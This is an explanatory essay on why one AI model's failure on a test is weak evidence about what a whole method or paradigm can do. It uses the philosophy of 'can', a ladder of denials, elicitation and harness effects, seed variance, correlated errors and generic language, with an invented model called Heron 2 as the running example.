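# Confusing one AI model's inability with the inability of a method or paradigm

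## What "can" and "cannot" say about an AI model

Researchers find out what an AI model can do mainly by giving it tasks and marking the answers. Each result concerns one model under one set of conditions, but people may draw much broader conclusions from it. One mistake is to treat a single model's failure as a limit on a whole way of building models. The opposite mistake is to conclude from a newer model's success that the older model could have done the task with better instructions. Both mistakes come from confusion about what "can" and "cannot" mean.

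Suppose a tester gives a language model fifty railway puzzles. Each puzzle contains a timetable of forty trains and asks for the quickest route between two towns. The tester's instructions demand the answer alone, without any working, and the model (call it Heron 2; it is invented, like the rest of this story) gets four right. People might write any of these sentences about it:

- Heron 2 solved 4 of 50 timetable puzzles under instructions to give a bare answer.
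- Heron 2 can't solve timetable puzzles.
- Today's language models can't solve timetable puzzles.
- Language models can't plan.
- Deep learning will never produce a machine that plans.

Only the sentence with the score reports the test result. A year later the same company releases Heron 3, which gets 47 right. Although nobody has retested Heron 2, someone writes that it was obviously capable of this too and that the tester just didn't know how to ask.

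### How a language model comes about

A developer first picks an architecture, the fixed plan of arithmetic that turns an input into an output. The plan includes a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. These are random before training, so the program produces gibberish.

The next stage is pretraining, in which the network guesses the next token (a word or a piece of a word) at each point in an enormous body of text. After each batch, the training program slightly adjusts the weights to make the real next token more probable. Post-training further adjusts the same weights with smaller and more selective material, such as example conversations, answers that people have ranked, and problems whose solutions a program can check. At some point the developer stops training and saves the result. A fixed set of trained weights is called a checkpoint. A single product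 name may cover several checkpoints over its lifetime, so it can be unclear which one "the model failed" refers to.

After that, ordinary use leaves the weights alone. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe the core of a language model as a function p_θ, where θ stands for the weights. Its input is a list of tokens and its output is a vector z, with one score for every token in the vocabulary. To get text in and out of this function, people have to build things around it. A tokenizer cuts the user's text into tokens. A sampling procedure turns the scores into probabilities, usually with the formula

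P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

and picks a token, which joins the input for the next round. T is the temperature: a low value puts nearly all the probability on the highest score, and a high value spreads it out. The prompt is the text that the process starts from. There may also be a harness, the software that feeds the model its inputs, manages its memory and carries out its actions, such as running code or searching the web.

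These choices can greatly affect performance even though they don't change the model's weights. If the prompt lets the model write out its working, the network runs once for every token it writes, and each step becomes input for later steps. If the prompt asks for only the answer, Heron 2 has just a few runs to handle forty trains. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a given model through prompts, sampling, time to reason or tools. Fine-tuning, a further and usually short round of training, is a borderline case because it does change the weights.

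### What "can" leaves open

Whether Heron 2 can solve the puzzles depends on which facts the speaker treats as fixed. Philosophers made this point about the word "can" long before language models existed. In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, Lewis (1976) describes a man who travels back to 1920 and, one day in 1921, lies in wait to shoot his own grandfather. He can do it, since he has a good rifle, a clear view and plenty of practice, but he also can't, since the grandfather lived. Lewis held that both statements are true because each is relative to a different set of facts.

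For Lewis, to say that something can happen is to say that it is compatible with certain facts. He used speaking Finnish as an example. Unlike an ape, he had a larynx and nervous system that made it possible, so relative to those facts he could speak Finnish. But he had never learnt the language, and relative to that further fact he couldn't: "don't take me along to Helsinki as your interpreter", he wrote. The more facts are included, the less he can do. Lewis thought a speaker may reasonably choose a narrow or a wide set of facts, but must not switch between them and then claim to have found a contradiction.

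The same goes for Heron 2. If only its architecture is fixed, perhaps it can solve the puzzles, since different weight values might work. If its actual weights are fixed too, it may not be able to. If it must also give a bare answer, its score of 4 out of 50 is strong evidence that it can't. A claim's held-fixed conditions are the things it treats as unchangeable, and most claims about AI leave them unstated.

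The linguist Angelika Kratzer developed this kind of relativity into a general theory of such words. *What 'must' and 'can' must and can mean* (Kratzer 1977) defines "must" by what follows logically from a body of assumptions and "can" by what is compatible with it. Let W_f be the set of possible worlds (complete ways things might be) in which all the facts in f hold. Then "can φ", relative to f, is true if φ happens in at least one world in W_f, and "cannot φ" is true if φ happens in none of them. *I Believe I Can φ* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan) gives the fuller version, in which context supplies both the relevant facts and a ranking of worlds, and "can" looks only at the best-ranked ones. The simple version is enough to show the effect of adding facts. Each fact added to f removes worlds from W_f or leaves it unchanged, which makes "can" harder to satisfy and "cannot" easier. Someone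 who says "cannot" while holding very little fixed is therefore making a very strong claim, because φ must fail to happen in so many worlds.

Brian Garrett, in Organon F's *Special Issue on David Lewis's "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"* (2026), objects that if "compatible" means "logically compatible", Lewis's account attributes abilities far too readily. There is no contradiction in a man's speaking Finnish without having learnt it, or even in an ape's speaking it. Speaking Finnish is also compatible with any number of facts, such as who is President, that have no bearing on whether the man can speak it. This worry seems small to me for a single checkpoint, because the weights, the input, the sampling rule and the random seed together fix the output, so a wrong answer under those conditions strictly rules out a right one.

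The objection is weak there because arithmetic determines the output, but it is stronger against broad claims. For example, nobody can find a contradiction in "a language model plans a railway journey", but that is hardly a reason to think that any language model will plan one.

### A ladder of denials

What "cannot" denies depends on what is held fixed, and the different denials form a ladder. Let S(m, p, r) mean that checkpoint m reliably solves the task with prompt p and the rest of the set-up r (sampling, room for working, tools, harness). The tester's own combination is m₀, p₀, r₀. E is the set of all elicitations (pairs of p and r), and E_b contains those that stay within a budget of b per attempt, with b large enough to cover any prompt the model accepts. C is the set of current models built by the method in question, F the set the method could feasibly produce, and A the set it could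 produce with no limit on scale. The table starts from the bottom rung.

| Denial | In symbols | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| This checkpoint failed under this prompt | ¬S(m₀, p₀, r₀) | An error in the test or its scoring |
| It fails under every prompt | ∀p: ¬S(m₀, p, r₀) | One prompt that works on m₀ |
| It fails under every elicitation within a budget | ∀(p, r) ∈ E_b: ¬S(m₀, p, r) | One affordable set-up that works on m₀ |
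| Every current model fails | ∀m ∈ C, ∀(p, r) ∈ E_b: ¬S(m, p, r) | One current model that succeeds |
| No model the method could feasibly produce succeeds | ∀m ∈ F, ∀(p, r) ∈ E_b: ¬S(m, p, r) | One such model, now or later |
| None could at any scale | ∀m ∈ A, ∀(p, r) ∈ E: ¬S(m, p, r) | One such model, or a proof that one could exist |

Each denial covers all the cases that the weaker ones cover, and more. Suppose there are only 100 prompts worth trying, 20 set-ups and 30 current models, and the tester has tried one combination. "Under every prompt" covers 100 combinations, "under every elicitation" covers 2,000, and "every current model" covers 60,000. The cases covered by the two strongest denials can't even be listed, because most of the models don't exist.

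Two things follow. A counterexample to a weak denial also sinks all the stronger ones, so the stronger claims are exposed to refutation from more directions. And since each denial entails the weaker ones, nobody can coherently think a stronger one more probable. Someone who is 80% sure that Heron 2 fails under every prompt can be at most 80% sure that no language model will ever solve the puzzles. (A proof about an architecture could establish a strong denial in one go, but then the weaker ones come along with it.)

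The definition of S includes the word "reliably" to rule out success by chance. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It will eventually produce any given answer, but it would be silly to credit it with the ability to produce that answer. Prompts that contain the solution raise a similar problem. A model that copies the solution has solved nothing, but unless such prompts are excluded, the claim "it fails under every prompt" would be false of almost any model. Tools raise the same question, since Heron 2 may only have to run a route-finding program if it is given one. It is up to the person making the claim to decide whether that counts, and preferably to state the decision.

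The ladder also keeps the task fixed, though how to describe the task is a further choice. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) shows how detailed a description of an ability can be: a woman may be able to drive a minibus, to drive it along narrow icy roads, or to do that one-handed. "Heron 2 can't solve timetable puzzles without written working" is similarly detailed, and the test supports it fairly well. "Language models can't plan" generalises from the puzzles to all planning, as well as from Heron 2 to all language models. Harding and Sharadin use the term "operationalisation construct" for the choice of test items and of what counts as success. A poor match between that choice and the ability of interest can undermine an inference even when the claim stays on the same rung of the ladder.

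### What counts as the model

The three weakest denials all concern "this checkpoint", so it matters what counts as part of the checkpoint. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and parameters, regardless of the hardware it runs on. They treat the tokenizer, the sampling procedure, the prompt and the rest of the scaffolding as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where someone takes an eye test. Their reason is that researchers vary these things in practice and still talk about the same model.

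Harding and Sharadin generalise this into what they call the fixed-point perspective, on which it makes sense to count a feature as part of a model to the extent that it stays the same across all evaluations of the model. This matters for commercial products. Someone who reaches a model through a web page can change the prompt and little else, because the company controls the hidden instructions and the content filters. If a filter blocks every output of some kind, then on their account the underlying model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs, but it lacks the ability as deployed. A tester who sees only the web page learns about the deployed model, and may easily report that the underlying model lacks the ability.

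Elaborate scaffolding can make it unclear whether the same model did the task. Suppose an engineer wraps Heron 2 in a program that splits up each timetable, calls the model two hundred times and checks the routes, and this system solves the puzzles. If the weights define the model, this is a same-model reversal, because the weights that people had called unable have done the task under better elicitation. But Harding and Sharadin think it is also appropriate to count very complex scaffolding as a change to the architecture, which makes a new model. They regard the choice as largely a matter of convention. That seems right, though people who follow different conventions can agree on every fact and still argue at length about whether Heron 2 "really" solved the puzzles.

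### Competence and performance

Even when it is clear which model is meant, failing a test does not prove that the model lacks the ability. Harding and Sharadin borrow a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying ability, and performance on a given occasion. Their example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He gets them wrong in a dark room, but nobody would say he has lost the ability. Lewis makes a similar point about his time traveller, who may miss because of a sudden noise even though he was able to hit his target.

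There are many ways to elicit an ability from a language model. Harding and Sharadin list prompts with worked examples, prompts that call for step-by-step reasoning, changes to the sampling procedure, and "jailbreaks", which get a model to answer questions it would otherwise refuse. Even splitting the input into tokens differently significantly improved results on a set of abstract visual puzzles. They argue that in all these cases, only the method of eliciting the ability changed.

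Harding and Sharadin think that most people in machine learning already use "able" in a matching sense, where a model is able to do a task if there is *some* set of background conditions under which it does the task reliably. Taken strictly, then, "Heron 2 can't solve timetable puzzles" means that no set of background conditions would work, but the tester has tried only one. Harding and Sharadin's own testing procedure tells the evaluator to try several sets, and then to conclude that the model is not able if there is no set under which it succeeds. But the evaluator has not tried every set, so in practice a negative verdict is always provisional.

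A definition with "some" may also seem too generous, since it would count Heron 2 as able to solve the puzzles even if it solves them only under one bizarre prompt that took a team a month to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) has a useful distinction for this. A tennis player without a racquet still has a general ability to serve. If she can serve only on a windless day and a perfect court, that ability is general but "local", meaning that she can exercise it only in a narrow range of circumstances. Heron 2's ability would also be local. Whether a local ability is good enough depends on why one is asking. It probably isn't for someone who wants to sell train tickets, but it may be more than enough for someone who worries about a dangerous ability.

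Correct answers can also be misleading evidence of an ability. Harding and Sharadin cite work on BERT, an early language model from Google, which scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its score came from shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and it did worse on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. So they count an output as evidence only if the best explanation of it is that it was directed at the task. They suggest testing whether the output changes when a relevant part of the input changes, and stays the same under irrelevant rewording. Heron 2's answer should change if a new departure time makes another route quicker, but not if the question is merely phrased more politely. Outputs that fail the test count as neither successes nor failures. If Heron 2 had replied to half of the puzzles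 with advice to ask at the station, those replies would be excluded as non-attempts.

Harding and Sharadin's account covers claims of the form "M is able to do φ", where M is a particular model. It does not cover methods or paradigms, and it's not obvious how it could, since a method has no weights that could encode a competence. A claim that a method can do something has to mean that some model built by that method would have the competence.

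### The two errors

An overgeneralised failure is an inference from a weak denial to a strong one. Someone observes ¬S(m₀, p₀, r₀), or perhaps a somewhat wider failure across several prompts, and concludes that no model the method could produce will succeed. The conclusion may be true, and there may be other good grounds for it, but the failed test alone does not establish it. Bare plurals make this mistake easy to miss. "Language models can't solve timetable puzzles" can refer to the models on sale this year or to any model that anyone could ever build this way. A writer can collect evidence for the first reading while readers take away the second, which is the wavering that Lewis warned about.

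When a success is credited to the wrong model, it seems to refute a claim lower on the ladder than the one it actually refutes. Heron 3's score establishes S(m₁, p, r) for a new checkpoint m₁. If both models come from the same method, that refutes the claim that no model of this kind could ever solve the puzzles. It does not refute the claim that every model available a year earlier failed, or the claim that Heron 2 fails under every elicitation within the budget, because both are about other weights. Inferring from Heron 3's success that Heron 2 has the ability requires the further premise that the new weights made no difference. That premise may sometimes be true. Heron 2 might well have solved the puzzles with room to write out its working, and running it again would test this, if the company still offers it.

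## Why one model's failure is weak evidence about a method

Long before language models, people saw one machine fail at a task and concluded that no machine would ever do it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) discussed examples of this reasoning under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities". People who argue this way grant that machines can do everything mentioned so far, but say that nobody will ever make one do some further thing, such as fall in love, learn from experience, or enjoy strawberries and cream.

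Turing noticed that people usually offered no support for these claims, and he thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen. A man sees thousands of machines in his lifetime. They are ugly, each does one narrow job, and each is useless for even a slightly different one. He concludes, largely without realising it, that all machines must be like this. Turing called this scientific induction and said that a burnt child who fears fire is doing the same thing.

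The man in Turing's example has seen many machines, but they all come from one period, and most have very little storage. Turing linked many of their limitations to this small capacity, which is not a necessary feature of machines. Until shortly before he wrote, a machine that could store even a thousand digits was very rare. He compared people who reason like the man to English children, who may decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

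The point about storage applies well to trained models too, because the language models of any one year have similar sizes, data and training recipes, all of which developers can change. One difference is that Turing's man reasons from, say, typewriters and looms to digital computers, which work quite differently, while someone who reasons from Heron 2 to other language models is comparing systems built in much the same way. The diagnosis therefore counts more heavily against "machines can't plan" than against "language models can't plan".

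The other difference is that Turing could appeal to a fact about computers that has no counterpart for trained models. A universal computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any other digital machine if someone writes the right program. He therefore thought that even Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design, might in a sense have had abilities that Ada Lovelace saw no evidence for. But a language model gets its weights from training, not from a programmer, and training may never find a setting of Heron 2's weights that solves the timetable puzzles, even if one exists.

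Turing's theory explains why people hold such beliefs, but it does not show that the beliefs are false. To judge the inference itself, it helps to separate its premises:

1. The test was sound.
2. The elicitation was adequate.
3. The model represents the method.
4. The shortfall will survive more scale or data.

### Faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model gets the code and a description of a fault, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. After rapid early gains, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and observers could easily have concluded that the models were nearing their limit.

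OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found that at least 82 of the problems (59.4%) had defects that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable programmer. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. One problem's tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description didn't ask for, such as fixes for three bugs when it covered only one. Another 5.1% had other defects.

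OpenAI chose these 138 problems because o3 had trouble with them, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all fine, the overall rate would be 16.4%. The 59.4% figure is more relevant here, though, because the question is what to conclude after a model has failed. If those 82 problems were impossible, no model could legitimately score above 83.6%, and 80.9% would be close to the highest possible score.

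Parts of the test were also too easy. Every frontier model that OpenAI examined could recite some of the original fixes or problem descriptions, presumably because they were in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. OpenAI recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, some because the tests let incomplete fixes pass. A company that sells models has an interest in blaming the tests, though anyone can check examples like the missing function name.

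### Weak elicitation

A sound test can still mislead if the harness handicaps the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. The score compares the player's efficiency with that of human testers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its researchers looked at the attempts and found two problems with the harness. It threw away Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. It also deleted the oldest part of the game's record once the record grew too long. The researchers kept the reasoning and summarised the old material. With these changes, the same weights scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text. Sol also completed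 all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

The same model thus went from failing that game to succeeding at it, although its overall score of 38.3% is far from reliable success. The developer reported this result itself, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, found a similar gap with a later model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a less public set of games with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning and summarises long conversations.

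Programming tests show the same sensitivity. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, a harness made by the model's developer. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a larger gap for the older Claude Sonnet 3.5, which scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified under low elicitation and 62.2% under high elicitation.

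*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) distinguishes two ways a better harness can raise a model's average score. It may make the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve, or it may allow the model to solve a broader range of tasks. The average alone may not show which happened. If Heron 2 already solved a puzzle on one attempt in ten, repeating the original test would have given some evidence that "can't" was too strong, but if it never solved the puzzle until the harness changed, repeating the test would not have helped.

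The standard harness is still reasonable. ARC Prize keeps it to compare all models under the same minimal conditions, and believes that a future AI with fully general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. A low score under those conditions is good information, as long as people mention the conditions when they cite it.

### One draw from a method

Training starts from random weights and usually takes the data in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so the same recipe with a different seed produces a different trained model, or checkpoint. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish the "artifact" (one checkpoint) from the "procedure" that produced it. They trained Google's BERT model 25 more times with different seeds. On most tasks the original model scored within the range of the new ones, but it beat all 25 on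 a test of recognising duplicate questions and did worse than all 25 on a reading test. Small differences in the training set-up may explain part of this. Still, judging the procedure by the original checkpoint alone would overestimate its performance on the first task and underestimate it on the second.

Sometimes the random seed decides whether a model learns a skill. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than any in the training data. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could mostly do it and one that mostly couldn't, even though their data and settings were identical. The share of successful runs grew gradually with model size. Someone who trained only one model of each size might see a sudden jump at some size and conclude that the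 skill requires a model that large, when smaller models can learn it with a different seed.

Zhao and colleagues found something similar when they partly randomised an existing language model with half a billion parameters and retrained it 80 times on a mixture that included exam questions. Some of the resulting models learnt to give valid multiple-choice answers, while others' scores stayed near zero. A version three times as large learnt the format every time. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied ten random seeds at each of five model sizes in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. Some of the smaller models never learnt to continue a repeated sequence, but all ten did at 160 million parameters and at 410 million.

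These results come from small models and simple tasks, because nobody can afford to train a frontier model hundreds of times. They suggest that luck matters less as models grow, at least for a given skill, but it may matter just as much for harder skills that a large model can only just learn. Models built with the same method also differ in more than the seed, since developers choose the data, the size and the post-training.

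### Shortfalls that go away

Even a proper test of a typical model is evidence only about similar models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models. Astra later scored 62.7% with the standard harness. ARC Prize, which designed the benchmark, had also expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people, even in games it could solve. But with the more generous harness, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

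Other weaknesses do persist across versions. *ProbeLLM* (2026) presents an automated system that searches for a model's failures, and uses it to compare successive versions of commercial models. The paper reports that newer versions had lost whole categories of error, while some weaknesses remained as "stubborn, structural deficits". A test of a single version may not show whether the next version will fix a given failure.

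### Two ways to misread a failure

In advice to social scientists, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, list four possible causes when a language model fails at a task. Each calls for a different response:

- The task is beyond any language model, so the researcher needs a different kind of tool.
- It is beyond this particular model, so the researcher should try others of different sizes and families.
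- The model could do it, but post-training makes it refuse or distorts its answers. Careful rewording may help, as may another model or fine-tuning.
- The model could do it, but the researcher's prompt doesn't bring the ability out, so the researcher should test better prompts.

These two causes are hard to tell apart in practice. Argyle and colleagues illustrate the first with several leading models that failed to count the letter R in "strawberry". But those failures fit the second cause equally well, since a later model could still succeed.

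Argyle and colleagues warn against two mistakes. *Overinterpretation* means concluding that language models have some basic incapacity when the researcher had only written a poor prompt. *Underinterpretation* means blaming the prompt for a deeper problem, such as unsuitable training, which can lead researchers to spend a lot of time and money without getting any improvement.

People who have learnt to distrust "language models can't" are especially likely to underinterpret a failure, because there is always another prompt to try. Suppose Heron 2 still fails after its testers give it room for working, then worked examples, then a politer request, then a different order of trains. They could go on like this for a year, since each attempt can seem reasonable and it is easy to answer any suggestion of giving up by saying that the next prompt may be the right one.

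But repeated failures can be strong evidence that a particular model lacks an ability. Suppose each new prompt would have a 10% chance of bringing out the ability if Heron 2 had it. Fifty failures in a row would then have a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, if the ability was there. Someone who began with even odds should end up about 99.5% sure that it wasn't. (These numbers are invented, and real prompts resemble each other, so fifty real failures would be weaker evidence than this.) It is therefore sensible to decide beforehand how many prompts to try, and to conclude that the model probably can't do the task if they all fail. That conclusion is much weaker than one about language models in general, but it is often enough for a researcher choosing a tool.

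### How far one failure should move an opinion

Bayes' rule shows how much a failed test should affect someone's view of the whole method. The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 0.30 probability that language models have a built-in limit that prevents them from solving timetable puzzles. If they do, Heron 2 is certain to fail. If they don't, it may still fail for other reasons, with probability f. Then

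P(limit | failure) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × f).

If f is 0.9, the failure raises Ann's probability only from 0.30 to 0.32, because she expected the model to fail anyway. If f is 0.2, the same failure raises it to 0.68.

The four premises all bear on f because a faulty test, a poor harness, an unlucky seed or too small a model could each make Heron 2 fail even if the method has no limit. To claim that f is low, Ann needs reason to think that none of these is likely. A hard task that no model has come close to solving will usually have a high f. An easy task in a well-checked test, with a large model and a good harness, may have a low f, in which case a failure is informative.

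Each stronger denial in the ladder also implies that Heron 2 would fail this test, so the failure multiplies the probability of each by the same factor, 1/P(failure). That factor is about 1.08 when f is 0.9 and 2.27 when f is 0.2. The broad claims were less probable than the modest ones before the test, so they remain less probable after it.

Ann could test more models. Suppose four models fail, and their failures would be independent without a limit. She should then replace f with f⁴. With f at 0.9, her probability becomes 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.656), or 0.40. But if the models are so alike that they all fail whenever one does, the chance that all four fail is still 0.9, and her probability stays at 0.32. In an intermediate case, where each of the other three has a 97% chance of failing if the first fails, her probability is 0.34.

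Real models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared multiple-choice answers from 71 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Because the 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, it doesn't measure how often two models fail together, and Ann can't simply put it into her formula. But it suggests that she should not treat the failures of four leading models as four independent pieces of evidence.

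### What each result proves

The table compares a failure with the two kinds of success that people might cite against it. It assumes that the test was sound, the successes were reliable, and the set-ups stayed within the budget. Where a result doesn't settle the matter, the entry explains why.

| Denial | One failure | Same-model reversal | A successor's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| This checkpoint failed under this prompt | Proves it | Leaves it true | Leaves it true |
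| It fails under every prompt | Open: other prompts remain | Refutes it if only the prompt changed | Open: the weights differ |
| It fails under every elicitation within a budget | Open: other set-ups remain | Refutes it | Open: the weights differ |
| Every current model fails | Open: other models remain | Refutes it if the model is still current | Refutes it once the successor counts as current |
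| No model the method could feasibly produce succeeds | Open: most such models don't exist yet | Refutes it | Refutes it if the successor uses the same method |
| None could at any scale | Open, for the same reason | Refutes it | Refutes it if the successor uses the same method |

A failure proves only the claim in the first row, though it makes the others somewhat more probable. A single better harness can refute nearly all of those other claims by turning the failure into a success.

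People often mix the last two columns by changing the weights and the harness together. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a comparison that spread widely when Astra came out. People compared Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the less public games, but Astra had a harness that preserved its reasoning and Sol had the standard one. With the standard harness for both, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. TNW, a technology news site, acknowledges that its own launch coverage used the uneven comparison.

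### What the models have in common

Someone who generalises from failures has a good reply. Models built by one method share an architecture, a training objective and much of their data, so they probably share causes of failure too. A zoologist who dissects one frog learns a good deal about other frogs. On this view, studying one transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current language models) should likewise teach us a good deal about the others.

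*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose answers later became known. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, even though the models come from three different companies. The paper suggests overlapping training text, similar post-training and a common architecture as possible reasons. Correlations this high make one model's failure better evidence that other current models will fail too. They also make failures by four models poor evidence of a permanent limit, because the four failures may share a cause.

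The reply is even stronger when the mechanism behind a failure is known. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys many reported failures and calls some of them "fundamental", meaning that they usually come from the architecture and affect many kinds of task. One example is poor working memory, where earlier information disrupts a model's recall of later updates far more than it would a person's. Studies in the survey attribute such failures partly to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on different parts of its input, because it spreads too thinly in complex tasks. They also attribute them to next-token training, which favours familiar patterns over deliberate reasoning. If these explanations are right, they give a reason to expect the same failures in untested models.

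So induction across models has some basis, just as Turing's English children would have been right about most of the people they were likely to meet. But a cause that models share may not be essential to the method. Small storage limited most machines in Turing's day, and engineers removed that limit. Correlated errors don't show whether the cause lies in the architecture, which defines the method, or in this year's data and model sizes, which can change while the method stays the same.

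Song and colleagues report clear progress on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. GPT-3 largely failed the standard tests, while GPT-4o and o1-mini can solve many of them, although small changes to the questions still cause errors. They attribute the remaining gaps partly to architecture and training, but they also list step-by-step reasoning prompts among the attempted remedies for the fundamental failures. Such a prompt changes neither the architecture nor the training objective, so when it removes a failure, those two alone did not make the failure inevitable.

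## How studies of particular models become claims about all language models

Researchers who have tested one or two AI models often state their conclusions as generics, such as "language models cannot plan". A generic is a sentence that generalises about a kind of thing but leaves open how many members of the kind it covers. The subject here is a bare plural, meaning a plural noun without "all", "most" or "some" in front of it, as in "tigers have stripes" and "ducks lay eggs".

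No fixed proportion of cases makes a generic true. In *Generics: Cognition and Acquisition*, the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie (2008) notes that people accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" even though about 99% of mosquitoes don't carry it, and reject "books are paperbacks" even though most books are. Leslie thinks generics express a basic way of generalising that children have before they learn to handle words like "all" and "most". On her account, people generalise especially readily from striking or dangerous properties, so a few infected mosquitoes are enough. If she is right, one memorable mistake by a chatbot may be enough to make "language models can't count" sound true.

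Generics also tolerate exceptions. A three-legged dog doesn't refute "dogs have four legs". Similarly, someone who has said "language models can't solve timetable puzzles" can call Heron 3 an exception after hearing about its 47 correct answers, even if readers took the sentence to mean that no language model could solve them.

Scientists in other fields write this way too. *Generic language in scientific communication* (DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues, 2019) examined the titles, highlights and abstracts of 1,149 psychology articles and found at least one generic statement of results in 89% of them. Such statements were about as common in articles with small samples as in those with large ones. In follow-up experiments, readers judged results to be more important and more widely applicable when the wording was generic. The studies were about people, but generic wording probably affects readers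 of AI papers in much the same way.

### Old failures in new citations

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were making general claims about what systems couldn't do well before ChatGPT. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argued that his colleagues had become so wary of hype that they often "underclaimed", making current systems sound weaker than they were.

His first example concerns SQuAD, a reading test in which a model gets a passage and has to answer a question about it. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang wrote a program that added distracting sentences to the passages. The additions didn't fool people, but they fooled many of the best systems of the time. Bowman set the best of those systems, ReasoNet, beside two newer models that other researchers had tested on the same material. The scores are F1 scores, which measure how well the words of a model's answer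 match those of the correct one:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer, and R is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gives. A perfect score is 100.

| Passages | ReasoNet (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| With harder distractions | 39 | 64 | 69 |
| With easier distractions | 50 | 72 | 77 |

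On the harder set, the gap to a perfect score shrank from 61 points to 31 in two years. Distracting sentences still lowered XLNet's score by 20 points, compared with 42 for ReasoNet. A writer in 2020 could fairly say that such sentences still hurt reading systems, but could not rely on the 2017 scores to say how much.

Yet researchers went on citing the 2017 result as if it described newer systems. Bowman's main example is a 2020 paper by Tal Linzen, which cited it to support the claim that "current deep learning systems" behave unpredictably, and unlike people, on data that differs from their training data. But the systems that Jia and Liang tested had learnt the reading task from scratch. By 2020, developers were pretraining their models first, so the method had changed as well as the models.

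Sometimes the experiments themselves used outdated models. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers that analysed pretrained models at NAACL 2021, a major NLP conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, which dates from autumn 2018. The median gap between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years. At another conference later in 2021, it was two years.

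This delay could greatly change the conclusions. In a Winograd schema, the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to, as in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". On one set of these problems, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model with a very similar architecture, got 96% right. Bowman pointed out that researchers could usually run analyses designed for BERT on DeBERTa unchanged. BERT's result was still correct, but DeBERTa's success showed that it was a poor basis for claims about models of that general type.

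Bowman also objected to how people cited tests that researchers built to defeat a model. In adversarial data collection, people write questions while interacting with a model and keep the ones it gets wrong. Suppose a model answers 95% of ordinary questions correctly. It would score zero on a test made up of the other 5%, and similar models would probably do badly too. Even a careful person might score zero on such a test, because reasonable people disagree about the answers to some questions. These tests can help researchers find weaknesses, but the scores don't measure how often a model fails in general. Bowman found papers that didn't mention how the questions were chosen and concluded, for example, that language models ignore negation.

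He proposed a rule for anyone who describes a model's failure on a test. They should make clear:

- what kind of model failed;
- whether it is much less capable than the best current models in the area;
- whether someone designed the test to trick that model or one like it.

Bowman deliberately applied the rule only to failures. Developers usually check that a new model can still do what its predecessor did, so they soon retest any outdated claim of success. But few people check whether a new model still fails where an old one did, so outdated claims of failure can circulate for years.

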